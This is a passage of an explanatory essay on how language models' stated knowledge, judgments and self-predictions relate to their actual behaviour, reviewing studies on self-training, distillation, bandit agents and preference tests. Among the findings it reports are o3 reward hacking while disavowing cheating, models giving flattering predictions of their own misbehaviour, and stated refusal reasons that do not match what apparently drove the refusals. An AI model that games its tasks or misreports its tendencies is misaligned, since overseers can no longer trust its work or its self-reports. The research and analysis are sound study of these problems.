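Baines and colleagues invented a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter. The clerk must choose based on things like skill and how much work each crew has already had, and never on price. After training a model on documents about the charter, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In later cases where a different crew was cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

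The researchers then trained another copy in the same way, except that in 164 of the examples, or 2%, the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. This copy followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, both copies described the charter and endorsed it about equally. This small change in the examples had produced a judgment-behavior gap that conversation alone would not have revealed.

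The change in behavior makes some sense because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so every example that distinguished the motives favored price. A person who had studied the charter might still have dismissed the 164 exceptions as mistakes, but the model evidently did not. Li and colleagues' documents gave more protection. When 2% of Qwen2.5's demonstrations went against the spec, the misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% if the model had been trained on the documents, compared with 65% if it hadn't.

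Models also had trouble following rules that appeared only in their training documents. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules and covered the other two only in the documents. One model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that was not trained on documents about the charter. Another model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its copy. The documents contained worked examples of the two rules, and the benefit shrank when the researchers replaced these with general descriptions.

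Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in other ways, apparently because they associate cheating with being bad. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to break this link by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favorably and approved more of its own cheating, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Telling the original model during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehavior. The documents were better at linking cheating to something new, such as a particular ethical view, than at overriding a link the model already had.

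### Broersen's argument that training cannot make the connection

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025), Broersen argues that a chatbot's behavior never depends on the knowledge it reports. His main example is a chatbot that states the rules of chess perfectly and then makes an illegal move. On his account, it learned to state the rules from texts about rules and to play from records of games, and nothing connects the two. They usually agree, he argues, because the people who wrote the texts knew the rules and followed them. More training makes them agree more closely, but he thinks this only hides the disconnect.

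Broersen supports this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on books that get the rules of chess wrong but show games played correctly. The model would learn to state the false rules but play by the true ones, and nothing in its training would reveal the contradiction. He concludes that what a model states and what it does must be independent.

Baines and colleagues came close to building such a model: theirs endorsed the charter but usually chose the cheapest crew. Broersen is therefore right that training can separate what a model endorses from what it does, but this doesn't show that the two are independent in every model.

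Broersen also gives a test for whether behavior depends on knowledge, which is whether different knowledge would have led to different behavior. The cheese experiment comes close to this test. The two copies of Llama had the same demonstrations but different documents, and they behaved differently.

Broersen could reply that the documents changed the models' statements and behavior separately, so the statements still didn't cause the behavior. This is a good reply to the cheese experiment, but it works less well against another of Berglund and colleagues' tests. They trained models on some documents stating that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin, and on others stating that Pangolin answers in German. No document connected Latent AI with German, so the models had to combine the two facts to answer in German as Latent AI's assistant. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models did so most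 of the time. The ability is fragile, since no model scored above 9% across all seven tasks, but even limited success counts against Broersen's claim that it never happens.

Written reasoning gives knowledge another way to affect behavior. Broersen accepts that instructions in a prompt can guide what a chatbot does, and a rule that the model writes out before acting can guide it in the same way. But one of Baines and colleagues' models sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew.

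Broersen also considers the objection that people, too, fail to act on what they know. He answers that a person shown the contradiction will give reasons, reflect, and change either the behavior or the belief, while a chatbot only apologizes because it was trained to. A chatbot can in fact correct an answer, but the correction normally lasts only as long as the conversation, because the model's weights stay the same. Developers can make it last by training the model on the corrected answers. Kutasov and colleagues did this by having Claude rewrite its advice to fit the constitution and then training Claude on the result. Training on advice that had not been rewritten hardly changed Claude's behavior.

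## Training on the model's own judgments

When Claude trained on its rewritten advice, its judgment of its own drafts changed how it later behaved. In a simpler version that developers often use, the model writes several answers, judges them, and trains on the ones it prefers. If it judges better than it writes, its writing should improve. The result can look like knowledge compilation, because a check that used to be a separate step becomes part of how the model writes.

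### Generate, judge, train

Suppose a model writes 100 legal briefs, and 40 of them are good because they cite only real cases. The model then checks every brief. It accepts 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones:

| | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good briefs | 40 | 32 |
| Bad briefs | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Of the 50 accepted briefs, 32 (64%) are good. If the developers train the model until its briefs resemble the accepted ones, 64% of its briefs will be good instead of 40%, without anyone having to tell the model which cases were real.

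In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), an early method of this kind, a model criticized and revised its own answers according to written principles, then trained on the revisions. It also compared pairs of answers, and its preferences supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. In Meta's "Self-Rewarding Language Models" (2024), a model scored its own answers and learned to prefer those with high scores. The researchers then repeated the process with the improved model.

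Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap: Examining the Self-Improvement Capabilities of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure how much a model can gain from this. The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement in average quality when a model's own judgments filter or reweight its outputs:

gap = J(f[w]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the average quality of the model's outputs, and J(f[w]) is the average after the judge gives each output a weight *w*. In the example, accepted briefs have a weight of 1 and rejected briefs 0, so the gap is 0.64 − 0.40, or 24 percentage points.

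The generation-verification gap differs from the judgment-behavior gap. A model that never writes a good brief has a generation-verification gap of zero even if it is a perfect judge, because it has no good briefs to choose from. For self-training to work, the model's outputs must vary in quality, its verdicts must correlate with that quality, and the training must make the model write more outputs like those it accepted.

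### Why the gains stop

If the judge stays equally accurate, a second round raises the share of good briefs further. The model now writes 64 good briefs and 36 bad ones. The judge accepts an average of 51.2 of the good ones and 10.8 of the bad ones, so about 83% of the accepted briefs are good. A third round would bring this to about 93%.

But the judge will probably become less accurate, because training on the 18 bad briefs it accepted makes the model write more like them. In the extreme case, the judge always gives the same verdict on the same kind of brief, so after one round the model writes only the kinds that the judge accepts. The judge then accepts everything in the second round, and the share of good briefs stays at 64%.

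Song and colleagues repeated the process with four sizes of Qwen-1.5, a family of open models, on school mathematics problems. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the largest model as in the smallest. In the two smallest models, accuracy rose by more than the filtering could explain, because they had also learned to write their answers in the format the test required. Comparing only the scores before and after training would have made this extra gain look like better mathematics.

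The models also gave less varied answers. After more rounds, they were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge fails to recognize some rare correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If its judge accepts 30% of the correct answers but 60% of the mistakes, only about 5% of the accepted answers will be correct, so training on them will make the mistake more common.

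### When the judge has nothing to add

On factual questions, filtering their own answers barely helped the models in the same study. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed this by less than half a percentage point. Song and colleagues expected this because they think a model either knows a fact or doesn't. That seems too simple, since Gekhman and colleagues found that models judged facts better than they generated them. But the list of answers in Gekhman's study always included the correct one, which may be missing in self-training because a model can choose only from answers it has written.

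Small sudoku puzzles, like the switch puzzle, are much easier to check than to solve. The largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% when it filtered its own solutions, but the smaller versions, surprisingly, gained nothing. Checking also takes some skill, and Song and colleagues suspect that models see many checked mathematics problems in training but few checked sudokus.

The models also graded their own answers leniently. When they scored them from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10. Combining different kinds of verdict helped somewhat. On the mathematics problems, the largest Qwen-2 model gained 2.5 points with the best single kind of verdict, and 3.7 points when accepting only answers that passed three kinds.

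This kind of training doesn't contradict use specificity. The model's judgments choose the examples, but what it practises is producing them.

### Changing the judgments instead

A developer can also reduce the judgment-behavior gap by making a model's judgments fit its behavior. Rodriguez and colleagues, who found the model that called olives a kind of fruit and then denied it, did this with their training method, RankAlign. The method uses pairs of questions with proposed answers, such as whether olives are fruit and whether a poodle is a mammal. If the model is more likely to write "fruit" in the first case than "mammal" in the second, the training makes it more likely to answer "Yes" to the first question than to the second.

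The penalty for each pair is −log σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the log-probability of "Yes" for the question that should rank higher, *b* is the same for the other question, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. (The full version multiplies the difference by a constant.) If *a* and *b* are equal, the penalty is 0.69. If *a* is 2 higher, the penalty falls to 0.13. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers.

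The correlation between the models' judgments and what they were likely to write rose by an average of 31.8 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. It rose almost as much for words that had not appeared in training, so the models had not just memorized which questions to answer with "Yes".

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the model to write answers that match its judgments. The table shows how well Gemma-2-2B produced answers before and after each kind of training. The score is based on whether right answers were among the model's 100 most likely continuations and wrong answers were outside them.

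| Task | Before | Judgments trained to match writing | Writing trained to match judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a category ("a poodle is a kind of") | 83.7% | 83.8% | 90.2% |
| Find a synonym | 77.7% | 51.1% | 79.3% |
| Answer a trivia question | 88.6% | 44.5% | 71.6% |

The middle column shows that a model can become more consistent and also worse. If the model that invents court cases had this training, it might simply learn to approve of them. (The damage varied by model. The Llama models' trivia answers hardly changed.)

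The last column fits the results on self-training. Gemma judged categories very well, and training it to follow those judgments improved its writing. On trivia, where Song and colleagues found that judging adds little, its writing got worse. But training the writing increased the agreement between the two sets of scores less than training the judgments did, and on synonyms it reduced the agreement.

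The middle column is also the closest these results come to a test of use specificity, because the model practised only giving verdicts. This didn't improve its writing on any of the three tasks. However, the training rewarded verdicts that matched what the model already wrote, whether or not they were correct, so there was little reason to expect better writing. Practice in judging accurately might improve it.

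### Working out the right button and pressing another

A model can also learn from the results of its actions, without judging them first. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this with a room full of buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. If it settles on the first good button, it may never find a better one.

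One standard solution, called the upper confidence bound, scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the button gets more presses. In one of the study's examples, the red button has averaged 1.13 over three presses and the green one 0.54 over four. The bonuses are √(1/3) = 0.58 and √(1/4) = 0.50, so red scores 1.71 and green 1.04. An unpressed button has an infinite score, so the method tries every button once before comparing them.

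Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a larger model from the same family, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time. But even when its reasoning was correct, it chose the right button only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, 58% of the time. The two choices can differ only when some button is still untried, so in these greedy cases the model had worked out that it should press an untried button and then pressed one it had already tried.

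Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures: 89% for correct reasoning and 64% for greedy choices. The 58% and 21% seem to be shares of all turns, which would make them about 67% and 24% of the turns with correct reasoning. Either way, the model usually did not act on its own correct conclusion.

This is an unusually clear case because the model reached its conclusion and chose its action in the same answer to the same problem. It had already done the calculation, so poor arithmetic can't explain the failure. The experimenters removed the decision it had been getting wrong by making it press every button once at the start. It then performed almost as well as the standard method, so it could evidently handle the rest of the task.

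They then used reinforcement learning on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. The models wrote some reasoning before each press, and the button's reward was used to train both the reasoning and the press. After 10,000 updates, the 2B model tried a smaller share of the buttons than before training, but after 30,000 the share was about 12 percentage points higher than before training. The model also became less likely to press the button that appeared most often in its history. When the history contained few repetitions, it did this 35% of the time, down from 70%, but with many repetitions the rate stayed high. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

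Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. The training clearly improved the models' actions, but they compared correct reasoning with action only in the 27B model, which they didn't train this way. The smaller models they did train may have learned to follow their reasoning more often or to reason better.

This partly resembles human compilation, since the models improved by doing the task many times. But they still needed to write out their reasoning. When the 2B model trained without doing so, it barely matched an untrained model that could reason. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two copies of the model on 32,000 games played with the standard method. One copy was shown the calculations and the other only the button presses, and both learned to play about as well as the method. So the model could acquire the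 skill without the written steps, but only by imitating play that was already skilled.

### Leaving out the steps

Once people have compiled a skill, they no longer need the intermediate steps. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to produce the same change in models, and they also used the word "compile". The title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1).

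Their method first has a model answer questions using intermediate steps, such as rephrasing each question. For tasks with a single answer, the model tries each question several times, and the researchers keep the questions on which most of its answers agree. They then train the same model to give those answers without the intermediate steps. As in self-training, the model learns from its own outputs, but agreement between attempts replaces a judgment of each answer.

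The trained models often gave better immediate answers than before, and they used less computation than models that wrote out the steps. The method helped models ignore irrelevant or biased information in a question and judge other models' answers. Before training, the judge scored an answer in several parts and combined the results. After training, it gave a verdict directly and did better than the untrained model in six of eight categories, but worse in mathematics and in extracting information.

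Distillation failed for mathematics problems that need a longer chain of thought, as The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails* reports. Human compilation has a similar limit, since practice doesn't let anyone add three arbitrary numbers in a single step. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the first token of its answer, so some problems may need more tokens.

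Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. If a model makes the same mistake in nearly every attempt, this method will select that mistake and train the model to make it faster.

Training a model to answer immediately doesn't have to remove its ability to reason at length. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes student models that learned from a stronger teacher. A student trained only on answers with full reasoning still wrote 5,134 tokens on average when told not to think. Another, trained on a mixture in which 40% of the answers included reasoning, averaged 9,155 tokens when told to think and 847 when told not to. In people, too, practicing a rule until it becomes automatic doesn't erase the instructions they learned it from.

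*Program Distillation* (2026) compiles a model's reasoning into ordinary computer programs. These run without a model, so no model has to work through the reasoning steps, but the skill is now in the program and the model hasn't necessarily improved.

### Procedures that a small model could not use

*From Execution to Capability* (Dong, Zhao and Xu, July 2026) described a small model that, like the English learner, couldn't apply rules it had been given. The study used 80 problems in scientific programming, each divided into smaller steps. Another model compared successful and failed attempts and wrote general procedures for avoiding the failures, such as checking that the program has imported every outside function it calls, or that two arrays of different shapes line up before the program combines them.

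With these procedures in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B solved 21% of the problems, up from 15%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved 8.75% with or without them. The procedures evidently contained useful information, but the smaller model couldn't turn it into working programs. It did benefit on one kind of step, where the failure came from misreading a specification or calling a function wrongly. Its success rate on those steps rose from 9% to 24%, a difference of only about five steps.

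Dong and colleagues then had the 27B model write solutions with the procedures in view, and trained the 9B model on about 2,000 problems paired with these solutions. The 9B model never saw the procedures during this training. Another copy trained on solutions that the 27B model had written without them. The results for the 9B model, with no procedures in the prompt, were these:

| Training of the 9B model | All 80 problems | 30 held-out problems |
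|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75% | 3.33% |
| Solutions written without procedures | 13.75% | 6.67% |
| Solutions written with procedures | 20.00% | 10.00% |

The last column is the fairer test because the researchers used the other 50 problems to develop the procedures and choose between versions of the model. Its three figures represent one, two and three problems. On the smaller steps of the problems in this column, the model in the last row did slightly worse than the untrained one (27.9% against 29.3%). So the training clearly helped with problems like those used in development, but there is little evidence yet that it helps with others.

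When the researchers put the procedures back into the prompt, the model's score fell from 20.00% to 13.75%. They suggest that training had already built the procedures into its behavior, which made the instructions redundant or even disruptive. But the model had trained only on prompts without procedures, so any long addition might have lowered its score. Adding irrelevant text of the same length would test this.

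As in human compilation, examples of the skill helped where the stated rule had not, and the trained model no longer needed to be given the rule. But the 27B model applied the procedures, and the 9B model learned only from what it produced. In Anderson's theory, a learner compiles a rule by following the instruction herself. The 9B model was more like BR, the LISP student, when she copied a worked example than when she wrote her next function.

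### Rules given only in conversation

A user can also give a model a new rule without training, by stating it in the conversation. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would keep following such a rule after a distraction. The conversation first gave a rule and one to three examples. In one task, a tool for copying files took the destination before the source, the reverse of the usual order. After 10 to 15 turns of misleading material, the model had to use the rule without a reminder, and only its first attempt counted.

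The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded 76.7% of the time, while five doctoral students succeeded every time. The five best models did well on simple formatting rules (93.8%) but worse when they had to follow several rules together (60.0%). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark also tested whether models learn from bad experiences. For example, after a tool fails repeatedly in the conversation, the model should avoid it without being told. Models did much better on tasks that called for a preference (75.0%) than on those that required them to hold back a usual response (17.6%). After a user showed confusion, models stopped using jargon only 4% of the time.

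Qin and colleagues also report an overall score, on which no model exceeded 66%, but this score exaggerates how far the models fall short of human performance. A third of it measures how strongly an earlier text influences the model's creative writing. Even a complete transformation scores at most 95 on this measure, and a middling score doesn't mean that the model failed a corresponding share of the tests.

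Nothing in these tasks requires compilation, although the benchmark classifies them as tests of procedural memory. The whole conversation is about 500 tokens long, so the rule is still in the model's context when it answers. The failures look more like those in the children's card game, especially when the model had to suppress its usual response.

### Who does the learning

In Anderson's theory, people compile rules as a by-product of doing the task. In a language model, a separate program called an optimizer adjusts the weights afterwards to make chosen outputs more likely. Developers choose those outputs directly, or use a reward or the model's own judgments to select them.

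The optimizer can therefore teach a model things it never worked out for itself, as it did with the programs written by the 27B model. It can also strengthen behavior that the model judges to be wrong. If METR is right about o3, this is how o3 learned to cheat on tasks while still being able to recognize the cheating.

Human practice can reinforce bad habits too, since students who copy answers get better at copying. In ACT-R, a new rule at least has to compete with the old one on results. Reinforcement learning on real results, such as the rewards from the buttons, provides a similar test, but self-training doesn't, because an answer only needs the judge's approval.

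With the perfectly consistent judge described above, the model that writes legal briefs ends up inventing cases in 36% of them and approving every one. Its judgments and behavior now agree completely, but its own check, which would have caught most of its bad briefs before training, no longer catches any.

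## What a stated evaluation reveals about how a model will act

Asking each candidate model whether it would ever invent a case gives a law firm little help in choosing one to write its briefs, because almost every model answers no. Even when the answers differ, they help only if models that answer no invent fewer cases than models that answer yes. The advantage of asking is that it takes a minute, compared with days to check a hundred briefs for false citations.

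### Saying it and being disposed to do it

Many dispositions show themselves in more than one way. Ryle pointed out that calling something hard means that it would resist a push, make a sharp sound if struck, and hurt anyone who bumped into it. Similarly, an honest lawyer would return a lost wallet, admit to missing a deadline and, if asked, say that lawyers must not invent cases. Saying so is only one sign of honesty, and it requires no sacrifice from her.

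A sincere statement can still mislead. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when a Black student makes a clever remark in class, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something means having a cluster of dispositions to speak, act and react in certain ways. Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing all races are equally intelligent. He calls this in-between belief, because it isn't quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't.

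Tamar Gendler would describe such cases differently. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), she argues that someone who trembles on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon may fully believe it is safe, and that the trembling comes from a separate, automatic response.

A developer can evaluate a model without settling this dispute. The same model may condemn cheating, spot it in other people's work, predict that it won't cheat, and still cheat. These are four separate tendencies, and how much one reveals about another depends on how often they occur together in models.

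### How much a condemnation is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models cheat when they get the chance. When asked, 95% of the cheaters condemn cheating, and so do 99% of the others. That makes 95 cheaters and 891 others who condemn it. Learning that a model condemns cheating therefore lowers the probability that it cheats from 10% to 95/986, or 9.6%.

A model's answer is weak evidence of whether it will cheat, because nearly all models condemn cheating, including those that do it. OpenAI's o3, for example, disavowed its own cheating plan every time METR asked. The few models that don't condemn cheating are much more likely to cheat. Five cheaters and nine others fail to condemn it, so the probability that such a model cheats is 5/14, or 36%.

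Watching the model work is usually more informative. If a cheater cheats in one run out of five, its chance of getting through 20 runs without cheating is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. Only about one of the 100 cheaters would pass, along with all 900 others, so the probability that a model with 20 clean runs is a cheater is about 0.1%. Starting from 10% each time, the results are these:

| Evidence | How often cheaters produce it | How often others produce it | Probability that the model cheats |
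|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns cheating | 95% | 99% | 9.6% |
| Doesn't condemn cheating | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| 20 clean runs, if cheaters cheat in 1 run of 5 | 1.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 20 clean runs, if cheaters cheat in 1 run of 100 | 82% | 100% | 8.3% |

The last row shows that a short test is nearly useless for detecting rare cheating. It would take about 440 clean runs to bring the probability down to 0.1%. The runs must also resemble the work the model will do later. METR found reward hacking far more often on tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring function, so clean runs on other tasks would have been poor evidence that it wouldn't cheat on those.

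The 95% figure is invented. Asking the model how often it would cheat in a particular situation might separate cheaters from others more clearly than asking whether cheating is wrong.

### Asking models to predict themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such questions on nine behavioral evaluations, including reward hacking, lying under pressure and demographic bias. They used twelve models, counting three large ones twice, with and without written reasoning.

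One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one, with a separate rate for each of 23 school and university subjects. The researchers then asked the model how often it would give in on each subject, and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. For example, a model that gives in more often on law than on physics would score better if it predicted a higher rate for law.

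The average correlations across models and evaluations, published in September 2026, included these:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's prediction about itself, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction, given the same record | 0.28 |
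| The model's prediction about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Models predicted their behavior more accurately when they saw the exact items, but their predictions were about equally accurate whether the question was about "you" or about AI agents in general. If models had special knowledge of themselves, they should have done better when asked about "you". A model's predictions also fitted other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves. The larger models were no better at predicting their own tendencies.

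Models gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower. They gave themselves higher scores on a test of knowledge, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever asked about themselves.

The correlations address a narrower question than the law firm's. They measure whether a model knows on which subjects it misbehaves more, but not whether it knows that it rarely misbehaves. A model that answers 0% for every subject scores zero, even if it hardly ever gives in. Several of the large models behaved so consistently well on some evaluations that the researchers had to leave those results out, because there was no variation to predict.

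Other models' behavior was also a poor guide in some cases. In one evaluation, the model plays an airline's agent, and customers press it to make changes that the airline's policy forbids. Models differed widely in when they gave in, and one model's measured behavior did not help predict another's (−0.09). Self-knowledge would have been most useful here, but the models' predictions about themselves were barely better (0.11), even when they could see the test items. They may have found it hard to predict how a long conversation would go from its opening.

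Testing a model instead of asking it what it would do also has limits, because good behavior in an invented scenario may reveal little about behavior in a slightly different one. In the study, Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, then measured what the models did in them. This behavior correlated only 0.14 with behavior in the original evaluation, except for agentic misalignment, where the correlation was 0.56.

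### Whether a model can learn what it is like

A person who wants to know how often she interrupts people can think back over recent conversations. A model normally has no record of its earlier conversations. But developers can train it on such a record, and some researchers think this gives it real knowledge of itself.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. A model predicted its own behavior better than a second model did, even when the second had trained on the same record of the first's behavior. If both had relied only on that record, they should have done equally well. The researchers took the difference as evidence that a model has some access to itself that others lack.

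*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation. Two models can differ in what they learned before the experiment and in how they learn from examples, so one may be better at predicting itself without introspecting.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on 30,000 items, each of which showed a prompt and asked about the model's own next answer, such as what its second word would be. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its reports of its general tendencies and its actual rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, and the results for three other models were similar.

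They suggest an explanation based on procedural knowledge. When a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to teach the model to report that information. But on their account, the rate at which the model gives in across hundreds of situations "exists only procedurally", in the weights that produce each answer, and no single pass through the network contains it. Training can therefore teach the model about its rate only for the kinds of situations in the training data.

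The researchers present this as an interpretation and propose ways to test it. One is to have the model write its answer to each item before predicting its rate. If that improved the prediction, the model could already simulate itself but wasn't doing so when asked for a prediction. Another is to use a probe to look for the rate in the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gives some reason to expect a probe to work, at least for preferences. It reports a direction in the internal activity of two models that tracks which of two tasks they will choose, even as prompts change their preferences.

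*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a model's reports can reflect its general tendencies. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as choosing the riskier of two economic options, without describing the behavior. The models could then describe it themselves. One that had learned to write programs with security flaws wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

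The model couldn't have derived that answer from a general theory of AI assistants, since assistants don't usually write insecure code or admit to it. It learned a tendency from examples and could then state it, which should be impossible if tendencies exist only procedurally. However, Betley and colleagues gave their models one strong habit that showed in nearly every example. It may be much easier for a model to report "I take risks" than to report that it gives in to users slightly more often on law than on physics. The training may also have made words about risk more likely everywhere, including in the model's descriptions of itself. In that case the report would still be accurate, but we couldn't count on accurate reports of subtler habits.

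Another drawback of training a model on its own record is that the training changes the behavior the model is learning to describe. After this training, Blandfort and Pawar's models partly described how they had behaved before it. Similarly, someone who learns that she often interrupts people may stop, and her new opinion of herself is then out of date.

### Preferences that predict advice but not effort

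Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers, rather than how it would act, and see whether its behavior follows. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They had five leading models compare 72 potential donation recipients in pairs and used the choices to produce a ranking for each model. Direct rankings of 36 of the recipients agreed closely with the rankings from pairs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

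In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to advise on choices involving recipients they ranked low.

The researchers then gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better when they preferred the recipient, one did slightly worse, and two showed no reliable difference. Even the clearest effect was less than one percentage point. On longer tasks, such as finding security flaws, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few tests to detect a small one.

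The success with advice is less impressive than it looks because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and a model can answer both with the same comparison. For a model to answer a reading question well for the sake of a favorite charity, its preference would have to affect a quite different activity. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may also override such preferences, since a helpful assistant should answer correctly whichever charity gets the money.

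The models' stated reasons were also not always reliable. Sometimes a model declined a reading question and said that answering would be cheating, but its pattern of refusals suggested that it declined because of who would receive the answer.

In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. Seven models first chose between outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people of one nationality or another from a terminal illness. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94% of its other choices, so the preferences were consistent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. A panel of other models compared pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was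 at stake.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Telling the models to make an effort improved their writing, so they could evidently write better, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred did not improve it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes do not show that a model has goals it will work for.

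The last row complicates this conclusion. Models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the stakes sometimes did affect their work. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and that training may have taught the models to hold back. The set-up was also artificial. One of the researchers agreed, in reply to a comment on *Do LLMs have desires*, a LessWrong post about the study, that it is hard to keep a task realistic without hinting at the behavior one wants.

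### General statements and particular cases

Even the advice a model gives doesn't always match its description of that advice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, compared the two in 25 models. The researchers took statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions. They reworded these as statements about giving advice, such as "I recommend that people think before acting", and had each model rate its agreement. Their test, STAR, also contains 2,262 situations in which a user must choose between two actions, one that fits a statement and one that goes against it.

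In one situation, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged this case preferred to wait. Grok 4, a model from xAI, recommended booking the trip.

For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only situations that people disagreed about, so that an obvious right answer wouldn't determine what the models recommended. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

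This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, since a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't imply any particular share of impulsive recommendations. Many of the people also chose the impulsive action in these situations. The models also had to choose one action, although a cautious adviser might have asked the user for more information. Better evidence of the problem is that models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. That comparison doesn't depend on which self-rating corresponds to which rate of behavior.

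Slama and colleagues asked about the same recipients in both parts of their study, while Taubenfeld and colleagues compared a general statement with particular cases. This may explain much of the difference in their results. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein found a similar pattern in people when they reviewed the research in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977). They concluded that attitudes predict behavior well only when both concern the same action toward the same thing. For example, someone's opinion of recycling bottles predicts whether she will recycle them better than her opinion of the environment does.

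Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, found that a model's choices in particular cases can give some indication of its behavior elsewhere. They gave models dilemmas that set 16 values against each other, and ranked each model's values by how often it chose the actions that expressed them. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI is exaggerating the results of a medicine, but exposing it might end trials that are helping dying patients.

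When they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more, the answers gave a very different ranking. Both put privacy 14th when asked but first in the dilemmas. (As Mahajan and colleagues showed, the size of such gaps depends heavily on which answers a model may give.)

However, the models' choices did correlate with their behavior on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse to help with things like cybercrime. Across 28 models, those that favored privacy or truthfulness in the dilemmas did better on the test (correlations of 0.51 and 0.43), while those that favored care did worse (−0.48), perhaps because they were more eager to help. Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, when chance alone would produce about one. But several of the models came from the same families, so the results may partly reflect differences between developers.

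These choices are still closer to verdicts than to actions, so a model's verdict on a particular case may predict its behavior better than a general statement of its values. The law firm would probably learn more by asking the model "What would you do if you couldn't find a case to support this argument?" than by asking it whether honesty matters.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

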